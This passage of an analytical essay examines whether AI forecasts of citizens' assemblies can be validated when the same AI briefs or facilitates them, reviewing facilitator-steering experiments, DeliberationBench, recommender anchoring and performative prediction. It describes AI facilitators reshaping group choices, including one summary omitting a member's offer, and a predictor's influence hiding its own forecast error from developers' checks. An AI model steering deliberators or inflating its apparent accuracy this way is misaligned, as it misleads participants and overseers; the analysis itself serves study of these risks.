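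The first study, with 204 participants, compared three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each group worked with all three models, one per round, in random order. The instructions only asked the model to help the group explore its options and move towards agreement on an exact split.

The second study had 675 participants and included a round with no facilitator. It used only Gemini, under two sets of instructions. The summarising facilitator restated viewpoints, pointed out common themes and disagreements, and suggested next steps. The principles-based facilitator looked for six problems, such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and was supposed to speak only when it found one. Both sets of instructions told the model not to introduce its own ideas.

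The table gives averages for the second study.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during discussion (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance within groups) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
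| Felt heard (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, the main outcome. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in almost perfect agreement. The facilitators also did not make participation more equal, although many participants praised them for including everyone. Yet groups with a facilitator gave a smaller share to the Global Fund for Women, which invests in women-led organisations.

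According to the paper's abstract, participants also reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where facilitators influenced the outcome. The published questionnaire doesn't support this very well, since it had no question about trust, and ratings for satisfaction and feeling heard were almost the same with and without a facilitator. There is better evidence that people liked having a facilitator. Participants in the second study preferred facilitated discussion, and those who cared most about how the money was divided were the least likely to prefer the unfacilitated round.

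### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect changes in agreement. Their analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and they warn that they didn't calculate how many groups it would need. They allowed for multiple comparisons when planning the agreement tests but report no correction for the charities. With nine charities and two facilitators there are 18 comparisons, so about one should look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The result for the Global Fund for Women would survive even a strict correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0028 (0.05 / 18), because its reported p-value is below 0.001.

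More seriously, the observations may not have been independent. Each group discussed the Global Fund for Women only once, so about 75 of the 225 groups did so under each condition. Members who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same answer, so a test that treats their three answers as independent will overstate the evidence. With 75 groups per condition, a difference of 5.5 points reaches p < 0.001 only if the standard deviation of the groups' shares is about 10 points or less. The published transcripts suggest a wider spread. Members of one group began by giving this charity 40%, 45% and 60%, while members of another began with 0%, 20% and 30%.

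The test also compared final shares, not changes during the discussion. Random assignment should balance the groups' initial preferences, but some imbalance could remain with 75 groups per condition. The shift is plausible, but it needs replication with the group as the unit of analysis.

The evidence about a second charity is weaker. Groups facilitated by Gemini in the first study gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups with no facilitator, but only the second study included groups with no facilitator, so the comparison is between different sets of participants.

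The shifts changed real payments slightly. If every discussion had carried equal weight, the 5.5-point reduction would have cost the Global Fund for Women roughly $40.

### How a summary can move a group

Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that facilitators gave weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. One discussion in the first study shows how this could happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. A member called Bear had given the orphans 20%. Another, Alligator, had split everything between the animal charities but offered to change. In its summary, Gemini left out the offer and stated that Alligator's split might leave the orphans with 0%. Nine seconds later, Bear said that 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether everyone was comfortable with 50/50/0 and invited arguments for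 a symbolic amount for the orphans. All three accepted the split less than three minutes after the discussion began.

The group might have reached the same result by itself, since all three members preferred animals. But the summary turned one person's flexible preference into a definite proposal that the others only had to accept.

GPT-5 mini went further in another group. Before anyone had stated a preference, it offered three ready-made splits, one labelled "urgent need". It then averaged the members' proposals and asked them to accept the result. When one member did, it used that average as the member's proposal in its next calculation, so part of the facilitator's output counted as a member's input. This model had not received the second study's instruction to avoid introducing ideas, and it wrote about 580 words per discussion, compared with 100 from the three members together.

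Facilitators repeating unusual proposals could explain why the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which groups without a facilitator differed most. It doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money, because a facilitator could just as easily repeat an unusually generous proposal. It also doesn't explain why the principles-based facilitator, which mostly asked questions, had a larger effect than the one that summarised. Perhaps asking participants for reasons reduced support for a charity whose work some of them found vague, but the study didn't test this.

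A summary may also influence people by increasing the amount of support they hear. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined a 2021 online deliberative poll in which 617 participants from American colleges discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax, in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Each additional point of average support in a discussion was associated with a 1.60-point shift in the group's opinion on a 0-to-10 scale, after the researchers adjusted for initial opinions and differences between proposals. Among members who hadn't spoken about the proposal, the shift was 1.19 points.

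The relationship was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples or anecdotes. Whether they said anything new made no detectable difference. If that is right, a facilitator could influence a group by repeating well-supported points that members have already heard.

Suppose a group makes four statements for a proposal, four against it and four neutral ones, so the average score is 1.0. A facilitator then posts four summaries that repeat only the arguments in favour, and the average rises to 1.25. If the relationship were causal, and members treated the summaries like each other's statements, the group's opinion would rise by 0.4 points out of 10. A summary that gave equal space to both sides would leave the average at 1.0.

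Both assumptions are uncertain. The briefing material might have changed people's minds before the discussion, in which case the statements would reflect the shift instead of causing it. The result for silent members is only partial evidence against this, because they had read the same briefing. The poll also had no control group, and its moderator was software that managed the queue of speakers without summarising anything.

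### Seeking agreement or adding missing arguments

An accurate summary can still strengthen a majority, because the majority has usually made more of the arguments. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Delft University of Technology that compared two AI facilitators, one that looks for common ground and one that adds missing arguments. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed two Dutch climate policies: requiring homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. Each group discussed one policy with each facilitator. Every session lasted 15 minutes, with a pause every two and a half minutes for the AI to post a message.

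The supportive facilitator summarised what members agreed on, named the remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise. The balancing facilitator compared the discussion with profiles built from a climate survey of more than 12,000 people. It picked a type of person whose views were missing and presented evidence for that person's objections.

With the supportive facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had initially leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the balancing facilitator, most groups moved towards the middle.

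This fits the idea that summaries reinforce whatever a group already thinks, but the experiment is far too small to establish it. Like-minded groups can become more extreme without any AI, and no group met without AI for comparison. Each group also discussed a different policy with each facilitator, so the policy might explain some of the difference. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive.

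The balancing facilitator also poses a problem for an assembly meant to test a predictor, because it introduces arguments that nobody in the group had made and chooses them using a model of public opinion. If the predictor used the same survey as that model, members would receive the predictor's picture of public opinion just before their vote was used to check it.

### Facilitators that helped groups find the right answer

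Facilitation can also change a decision for the better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among candidates for an academic job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group had to pool it to find the best candidate. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and challenged early agreement. It didn't know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. With its help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

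A facilitator can therefore change a verdict without preferring an outcome or knowing anything about the options. The effect isn't reliable, though. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gave 281 groups of five a similar task, choosing a city to host a sporting event. GPT-4o got members to share more information but didn't significantly change the groups' choices. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without professional training, didn't significantly change them either.

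Both tasks had a right answer, so the researchers could tell whether facilitation had improved the decision, which they couldn't do for the charity task. Groups may have given less to the Global Fund for Women because they thought more carefully, or because of how the facilitator handled the discussion. Either way, the shift is a problem for testing a forecast of what groups would decide without AI.

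### What a 5.5-point shift does to a check

None of these experiments asked a model to forecast a group's decision. Suppose that groups without a facilitator would give a charity 40% of the budget, and that a model forecasts 30%. The same model then facilitates the discussions and lowers the share by 5.5 points, to 34.5%. The forecast is now only 4.5 points from the observed result, although it is 10 points from what the groups would have chosen without the facilitator. Developers who accept any forecast within 5 points would approve this one only because the model's facilitation moved the result closer to it.

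The same shift would have made a forecast of 50% look less accurate. Steering makes a predictor look more accurate only when it moves groups towards the forecast. As with briefings, this is more likely if one model both forecasts and facilitates, because the same error can affect its forecasts and its summaries. Nobody has tested whether facilitators shift groups towards their own forecasts.

The usual signs of a healthy discussion would not reveal the problem. A measure of agreement compares members with each other, so three people who all choose 40/30/30 get the same score as three who all choose 30/40/30. A change in agreement would not be suspicious either, since Goyal and colleagues found that disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions and shrank on the other 43 in a 2022 deliberative poll across 32 countries. Satisfaction surveys would not help, because participants in the charity experiment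 were equally satisfied with or without a facilitator.

### From five minutes to several weekends

Members of a citizens' assembly have far more opportunity to resist a facilitator than participants in these experiments, because they can return to a question later and object when a summary misrepresents them. Alligator's group had five minutes and no new information. Its members also knew that agreeing would give their choices more influence over the payout, so they had a reason to accept the first workable split. There is some of the same pressure to agree in assemblies that aim for a supermajority, but not in deliberative polls.

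More time could also increase a facilitator's influence. A misleading summary in a five-minute chat affects one decision, but notes from an assembly's first weekend may determine which options members discuss on the second. By then, few people will remember what the notes left out. The charity experiment can't show which of these effects would be larger. Its facilitators were small, fast models from 2025 with brief instructions, so its figures may not apply to newer or more carefully designed systems.

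The most important comparison missing from Parisi and colleagues' study is with trained human moderators, who also steer groups through whom they call on and what they write on the flip chart. A model might steer less than a typical moderator. But if one model facilitates every table or writes every briefing, the same bias affects them all, whereas the biases of different moderators partly cancel out.

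## DeliberationBench and the question of which AI influence is legitimate

The charity experiment could not show whether the facilitators had improved the groups' decisions or distorted them, because there is no correct way to divide money among charities. Most political questions have no agreed answer either. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that an AI's influence on opinions should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same question, a standard that doesn't require an agreed answer. It uses past human deliberation to test an AI's effect on the people who talk to it, whereas the proposals for predicting assemblies use new human deliberation to test an AI's forecasts.

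### Comparing conversations with deliberative polls

AI influence can be harmful if it gives one political side an unfair advantage, moves opinions without regard to the truth, or bypasses people's own judgement. Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberative polls largely avoid these harms, because participants meet people who disagree with them, question competing experts, and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. People who disagree about a wealth tax might therefore agree that a deliberative poll on it is a legitimate influence on opinion.

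The benchmark, which appeared in March 2026, uses four large American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held between 2019 and 2023.

| Poll | US participants in the data | Proposals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | 9 on taxes and benefits | An annual wealth tax on the richest taxpayers |
| Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | 12 on emissions and energy sources | New nuclear plants that minimise waste and risk |
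| Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | 8 on voting | A national holiday on federal election day |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | 36 on chatbots | Chatbots that are as human-like as possible, if users know |

The researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The comparison then has four steps:

1. For each proposal, they calculate how far average support moved between the poll's first and last surveys, on a scale from 0 to 10.
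2. They assign each new participant at random to one of 12 topics, a language model, and either a conversation about that topic or one about travel. Before the conversation, participants state their opinions on their own topic's proposals.
3. After the conversation, participants state their opinions again, which gives a second average change for each proposal.
4. The researchers test whether the two sets of changes are correlated, meaning that the proposals that gained most support in the polls also tended to gain most in the conversations.

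A correlation doesn't measure whether two sets of changes match in size or direction. If three proposals rose by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points in a poll and by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after conversations, the correlation would be perfect although the conversations had half the effect. It would also be perfect if the three had fallen by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 after the conversations, the opposite direction from the poll. The correlation is therefore informative only together with the individual shifts.

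### What the experiment found

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three quarters of them discussed their assigned topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers wanted to measure the models' normal behaviour, so their only instruction to the models was not to reveal their name or developer. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

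About 44% of participants who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American policy and 1.30 points on chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, and people seldom answer a question exactly the same way twice, so the conversations can't have caused all of the movement.

The changes were positively associated with those in the polls, both for American policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). Chance alone would rarely produce such associations, but p-values don't measure how close the resemblance is. Among people who had talked about travel, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Their conclusion that discussing the topic caused the resemblance is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so an association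 of the same strength would have been harder to detect.

The conversations didn't reproduce everything that happened in the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03). The spread of opinions shrank in the polls but grew by about 0.1 points after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

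All six models influenced opinions in much the same way, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversations were. The researchers find this similarity reassuring because it suggests that no single company's model has an unusual political effect. But it could be a problem for an assembly that used different models to facilitate different tables, because the models' biases might not cancel out as those of different human moderators partly do.

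The average change in opinion also doesn't show who changed their mind. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 7 and 10, each has moved up by 2 points and their order is the same. If they end at 8, 7 and 6, the average has also risen by 2 points, but the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. Goyal and colleagues propose to measure such changes in order with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after deliberation. It equals 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Adding this measure to a benchmark could help distinguish a chatbot that pushes everyone the same way from one that makes people reconsider their positions individually.

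### Why the older polls are an independent yardstick

The last of the four polls took place in 2023 and the six models came out in 2025, so nothing the models wrote could have reached the polls' participants or affected the results the models are measured against. If the models' influence differs from the polls', comparing the two will reveal the difference.

The polls did involve some AI. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, an analysis of the 2021 climate poll by Fishkin and colleagues, reports that an automated moderator ran the poll's 104 online discussion groups. The software gave speakers 45 seconds each, prompted silent members, intervened when someone was uncivil, and took the group through the proposals with some initial arguments for and against. It also asked members whether they had discussed a proposal enough. Such a moderator can affect a discussion, but there is little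 reason to think it pushed opinions towards those of language models that didn't yet exist.

The polls could also have influenced the models, since the models' training data may have included the polls' briefing material and results. This doesn't matter much if the aim is to find out whether a chatbot shifts people's opinions as a balanced poll would. A chatbot that has learned good arguments from a balanced briefing may be doing what Hewitt and colleagues want. But its performance on these proposals might not carry over to subjects that have no such poll.

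An independent yardstick can still be inaccurate. Experts had to choose what went into the briefings, and no choice of facts is completely neutral. The data are all American, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the method assumes people in another random sample would have changed their minds in a similar way.

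The 65 proposals also provide less evidence than 65 independent tests would. In the climate poll, participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always in favour of doing more about climate change. A chatbot that simply favoured climate action would move people in the same direction as the poll on most of those questions, so the benchmark's 12 climate proposals are not independent tests of the chatbot's influence.

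### How newer polls could lose that independence

Polls go out of date as facts and opinions change, especially on a subject like AI, so Kroner Dale and colleagues want a continual supply of new ones. One candidate is the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. Before adding it, the benchmark's developers would need to know whether a language model helped write its briefing or moderate its discussions.

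More of these events will probably use language models. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per participant. Stanford researchers are turning the lab's automated platform into a tool any city could use, according to Billington Lab's *AI-Driven Deliberation for Climate Adaptation Measures*. A separate Stanford platform, described in The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), has an AI moderator that writes consensus statements and the questions for the next round. Cities may have good reasons to use such tools, but the results would not be a standard independent of AI.

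Suppose a deliberative poll without AI would raise support for rent control by 6 points, while conversations with a particular model lower it by 4. The shifts have opposite signs, so the benchmark gives cause for concern. Now suppose the same model writes the poll's briefing, and its choice of arguments reduces support by 8 points, so the poll records a fall of 2 points instead of a rise of 6. The model's conversations now move people in the same direction as the poll, so the benchmark no longer gives cause for concern, although the model hasn't changed.

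Using another company's model for the briefing might not help, because the six models influenced people so similarly. Adding more polls wouldn't help either if each had a briefing from such a model. The benchmark would then measure whether models influence people consistently across private chats and public meetings.

Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to replace most of the human experiments with simulated users, validated on data from real ones. Each new model would talk to the simulated users, and an experiment with people would follow only if the results looked abnormal. This would save a lot of money, but if the simulated users failed to react to an unusual form of persuasion, nobody would run the experiment that could reveal it. Testing some models with people even when their simulated results looked normal would reduce this risk.

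### Did reasons change people's minds?

A chatbot that gives bad arguments can still move people in the same direction as a poll. One user might come to support wind power after learning what it costs, and another because the chatbot flattered her or left out every drawback. Both would count equally in the benchmark's average. Hewitt and colleagues accept this objection and warn that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms.

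Using polls as a standard also assumes that information, reflection and discussion caused most of the opinion changes the polls measured. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* provides some evidence of this for the climate poll. Fishkin and colleagues combined answers to 27 polarising questions into one score for each person's views on climate policy. Participants who became more convinced that climate change was a serious problem, or more worried about it, also moved further towards supporting climate action. This link was stronger among participants than in a control group of 661 people who only answered the surveys.

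This fits the view that reasons changed people's minds. But the surveys measured beliefs, worries and policy views at the same times, so some participants may have changed their policy views first, perhaps to agree with their group, and adjusted their beliefs afterwards. The same analysis of chatbot conversations would be useful, but it could not separate good reasons from convincing falsehoods, so researchers would also have to check whether the new beliefs were true.

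For such reasons, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A model trained this way might learn to move users in the right direction with whatever arguments worked best. Kroner Dale and colleagues consider a correlation near or below zero concerning, and they recommend also testing whether a model increases true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

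A mismatch may not be the model's fault. Its answers may include important information that the poll's experts overlooked, in which case its influence may be better than the poll's. Hewitt and colleagues would examine large differences case by case. But someone would then have to judge which information is good, and the benchmark was meant to reduce the need for such judgements.

### A true fact that makes a forecast look accurate

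The same difficulty arises when an assembly checks a forecast. Deliberation is supposed to change minds in response to good reasons. On one view, a verdict improved by accurate information from an AI is therefore better evidence of considered opinion than one reached in ignorance, and it would be perverse to discard it because the information came from a machine. On the opposing view, a check must be independent of what it checks, even when the influence is good. If a teacher predicts that a pupil will pass and then explains the one topic the pupil had missed, the pupil benefits, but the pass doesn't show that the teacher was right about how the pupil would have done alone.

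Suppose a predictor forecasts 70% support for a proposal to subsidise heat pumps. It also supplies a relevant fact that members would otherwise have missed, for instance that a trial in a nearby city halved heating bills. 68% of members support the proposal, compared with the 55% who would have done so without the fact.

The measured error is 2 points and the true error is 15, so the exposure has closed 13/15 of the gap, an α of about 0.87. The 70% figure was badly wrong as a forecast of what the assembly would have concluded without the predictor, regardless of the quality of the fact.

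If members could question the fact and hear from opponents of the subsidy, the 68% verdict is probably a better estimate of the public's considered view than 55%. The reason to trust it is that members learned the fact, not that it came close to the forecast. If the predictor had forecast 40% and supplied the same fact, the verdict would have been just as good, even though the forecast would have missed it by 28 points.

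Defenders of the forecast can reasonably reply that the predictor may have had information about the trial and forecast what people would think once they had it too, rather than what an uninformed assembly would think. Someone who wants a stand-in for the public's considered view has good reason to prefer this kind of forecast, and in that case the 55% is the wrong standard.

But a well-informed assembly would know more than the one fact the predictor supplied. Suppose independent experts would also have pointed out that the trial used newer houses than most people live in, and hearing this would have lowered support by 10 points.

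| What members know | Support for the subsidy | Distance from the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the predictor | 55% | 15 points |
| The trial's result | 68% | 2 points |
| The trial's result and the type of houses | 58% | 12 points |

Both facts are true, but the forecast looks accurate only when members hear the fact the predictor supplied. A predictor with enough true facts to choose from could push many verdicts towards its forecasts without any false statements. As with a slanted briefing, this need not be deliberate.

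The agreement would be better evidence if people with no connection to the predictor had chosen the facts without seeing the forecast. If they had found the trial and looked for objections to it, and the assembly had still reached 68%, the forecast would have passed a fair test of its claim about informed opinion. The source of a fact matters less than whether the assembly would still have heard it, and the objections to it, if the forecast had been different.

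Developers therefore need to decide in advance whether a forecast refers to an assembly without AI or to one that has all the relevant information. Otherwise they could choose whichever standard makes the forecast look more accurate. In the heating example, a 2-point error might persuade them to replace the next assembly with the predictor, although the assembly had shown only that members were willing to change their minds when the predictor gave them a good reason.

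### Strengthening citizens' own capacities

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies, besides producing recommendations, give their members practice in examining their own values, weighing evidence, listening, living with conflict, reaching shared decisions, imagining alternatives and guiding discussions. On this view, a simulated assembly has a serious defect even if its verdict is accurate, because no citizen gets that practice. Occasionally convening a real assembly to check the simulation would preserve little of this benefit.

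Chwalisz and colleagues use the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A complementary tool leaves people with a skill they keep without it, as practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic. A competitive tool does the work for people, and their skill declines. Few studies have tested whether AI tools for deliberation strengthen or weaken skills, so classifying them mostly relies on reasoning about what each tool does. The paper cites an experiment in which people performed worse at mathematics and reading comprehension after losing access to AI they had used for only ten minutes. This is weak evidence that AI weakens the skills of people who deliberate together for several weekends.

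When AI transcribes or translates, members lose little practice, because they would not have learned from doing that work themselves. When AI drafts a first summary or shortens a list of questions, it does some of the work that members would have learned from, but they can still examine and revise the result. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that leaving a group's interpretation of its own discussion to AI would remove the activity that makes the discussion deliberation.

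By these criteria, an AI that simply tells members about the heat-pump trial is a competitive tool because it finds the gap in their knowledge for them, while a complementary tool would help them find it themselves. In some Japanese assemblies, after an expert has spoken, members use a program called Cartographer to work out what they think and what they still don't understand. Each table then reviews the answers on a screen before its discussion.

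This gives members more practice, but they might never find out about the trial, and the people who live with the decision would suffer for it. Chwalisz and colleagues ask whether to accept a tool that leads to a measurably better recommendation, which members understand but could not have produced themselves, and conclude that there is no single answer. An organiser might reasonably put the quality of the decision first when lives depend on it, and the members' practice first when the stakes are low.

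Tools that strengthen members' skills can also make the assembly a less reliable check. Chwalisz and colleagues class an AI filter for members' questions to experts as a complementary use, because members still write the questions. In the Finnish energy assembly, however, ChatGPT's condensed list left out questions that challenged the expert's main message. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop Cartographer, warns that the order of its questions and the wording of its summaries can shape what people think. If the predictor ran such a tool, members might become better at deliberating while their verdict moved towards the forecast.

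## Ratings and rankings altered by displayed predictions, and drift over repeated rounds

Recommender systems, which suggest films or songs, run a loop much like the one between a predictor and an assembly. The system predicts how many stars a user will give a film, displays the prediction, and collects the user's rating. It then scores its prediction against that rating and learns from it. The trials of AI briefings and facilitators did not complete this loop, but experiments with recommender systems have, by showing people false predictions and recording how they responded.

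### False predicted ratings

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. Those who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the screen showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below the earlier one, new ratings tended to shift in that direction. Users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, but still rated towards the displayed numbers. Cosley and colleagues warned that ratings influenced in this way might be less useful for recommending films to other people.

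Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested people who were watching something for the first time, because someone who only half remembers a film may rely on any number shown on the screen. They had described the design in an earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. The others read that a recommender system expected them to give the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, but the researchers had made up both numbers. Some participants read the prediction before the episode and some after it, and some also read that the system was at an early stage of development.

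Ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. This gives some support to the linear model of influence, at least for judgements of this kind. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't simply repeating a number they had just seen.

*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by the same researchers, found that graphical displays of the predicted rating caused less bias than numerical ones, but none of the displays removed it.

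A star rating is much easier to influence than a vote on energy policy because it takes seconds, nobody has to defend it, and the prediction concerns the user's own taste. These experiments show that a displayed prediction can bias the data used to score it, but they give no usable estimate of α for an assembly.

### Inverted song rankings

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tracked the effects of false information for longer in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In their online music market, 12,207 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands, and could see how often others had downloaded each one. Once the market had a real ranking, the researchers inverted it for some later participants by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

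For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs, those that people liked most when they couldn't see what others had chosen, eventually recovered much of their popularity, so the market as a whole didn't settle into the inverted order. The false ranking still made popularity match the songs' appeal less closely and reduced the total number of downloads.

The parallel with assemblies is loose, because a download count shows what others have done, while a forecast estimates what people will do. It still suggests that a wrong forecast should do the least lasting harm to proposals with obvious merits. But the good songs could recover only because every song stayed on the list. If organisers drop a proposal because a forecast gives it little chance, members can't rediscover it.

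More recent work examines such loops in higher-stakes decisions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on predictions that influence their own outcomes. One of its running examples is a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. If the hospital then retrains the model on its records, the death will appear to support the estimate. The opposite can happen with a model that predicts readmission to hospital. A patient rated as high-risk may receive extra care and stay well, which makes the prediction look wrong.

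### Retraining on an influenced verdict

In the linear model, a predictor trained on verdicts it has influenced becomes better. In the earlier example, the unexposed verdict is 62%, the first forecast is 50% and α = 0.5. Suppose the developers use each verdict as their next forecast.

| Round | Forecast | Observed verdict | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 6 points | 12 points |
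| 2 | 56% | 59% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 59% | 60.5% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 60.5% | 61.25% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |

Each verdict contains some new information about what members would have concluded without seeing the forecast. Retraining on the verdicts adds that information to the forecast and halves its true error every round. The first check is still circular, but repeating it corrects the forecast.

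How quickly this happens depends on how the developers use old data. If they forecast the average of all verdicts so far, the early, heavily influenced ones still count. After ten assemblies that forecast would still be about 2 points too low, while a forecast based on the latest verdict alone would be almost exactly right. Real developers would have trouble seeing either process, because most of the steps in the table are smaller than the chance variation between assemblies of 100 people.

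### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, worked out when such a process stops changing. They call a predictor performatively stable if retraining it on the data that follow its release would give the same predictor. In the example, 62% is the only stable forecast. If it is published, the assembly returns 62%.

Their main theorem requires three numbers:

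- γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the predictor moves away from its best setting. It must be above zero, so that the best setting is unique.
- β limits how much a small change in the data or the predictor can alter the corrections that training makes.
- ε measures how far the data can shift when the predictor changes by one unit.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

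ε < γ / β

For a single forecast of a vote share, scored by its squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the linear model ε equals α, so the condition is that a change in the forecast moves the verdict by less than the change itself. By the theorem, the distance to the stable predictor is also multiplied by at most εβ/γ each round, which is why it halves at α = 0.5.

For each of these three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never settles without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that retraining is not guaranteed to settle unless all three hold.

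Stability also does not guarantee that a predictor is the best available. The data collected after a stable predictor's release give no reason to change it, but a different predictor might have produced different data and fitted them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable predictor has the highest error of any available, once people's reactions are taken into account. In the vote-share example, by contrast, the stable forecast is also the correct one, so retraining can preserve or create an error only if something is added to the example.

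### Influence close to complete

At α = 0.95, the first forecast of 50% produces a verdict of 50.6%. Retraining still reduces the true error, but takes about 14 assemblies to halve it. With one assembly a year, the forecast would take about 14 years to move from 50% to 56%. The measured error is only 0.6 points from the start, so the developers would probably have stopped checking long before then.

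Slow correction does more harm when opinion is changing. Suppose the forecast starts out exactly right, and unexposed support then rises by one point from each assembly to the next. At α = 0.5, the forecast ends up 2 points below unexposed support, and at α = 0.9 it is almost 9 points below after twenty assemblies. The measured error, which compares the forecast with the verdict, is close to 1 point in both cases, because stronger influence pulls the verdict closer to the forecast and hides the larger true error.

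A displayed number alone is unlikely to have this much influence, since α was about 0.14 in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment. A value near 1 is easier to imagine if the same predictor also writes the briefing, condenses the questions and summarises the discussions. Trust could raise α further, because people gave more weight to recommendations from systems they thought reliable. A predictor that seems accurate because of its influence may therefore gain more influence at the next assembly.

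### A response with a threshold

People often react more to which side of a line a forecast falls on than to its exact value. Suppose an assembly would give a proposal 52% support if no forecast were shown. If the forecast is below 50%, organisers expect the proposal to fail and give it little time, and support falls by 10 points. If the forecast is 50% or more, they put the proposal at the centre of the programme, and support rises by 10 points.

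A forecast of 42% is then followed by a verdict of 42%, and a forecast of 62% by a verdict of 62%. The measured error is zero in both cases, although each forecast is wrong by 10 points. Two companies whose first forecasts were 49% and 51% would be 20 points apart after one round of retraining, and each company's forecasts would match its verdicts from then on.

The correct forecast does worse. If the developers publish 52%, the verdict is 62%, and they conclude that their forecast was 10 points too low. Retraining then makes an accurate forecast inaccurate and keeps it that way. This is drift in the full sense, and it can happen without a biased predictor or a mistake in the first forecast.

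Forecasts of passage and rejection can both be self-confirming only if the shift they cause is large enough to move support across 50%. A 10-point shift can do this if support without a forecast would be between 40% and 60%. A smaller shift is enough on a closely divided issue. If the whole 8.1-point effect in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment had come from which side had the majority, the shift would be about 4 points in either direction. Support of 52% would then become 48% or 56%, so the forecast would decide whether the proposal passed. At 62% support, the same shift could not create a majority against it.

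Members might also move against the forecast, out of resentment or complacency. Suppose forecasts below 50% raise support from 52% to 62%, and other forecasts lower it to 42%. With retraining, the forecast then alternates between 42% and 62%, missing by 20 points every time. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable predictor may not exist, using an extreme case in which the outcome is always the reverse of the forecast.

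### Choosing among predictors at random

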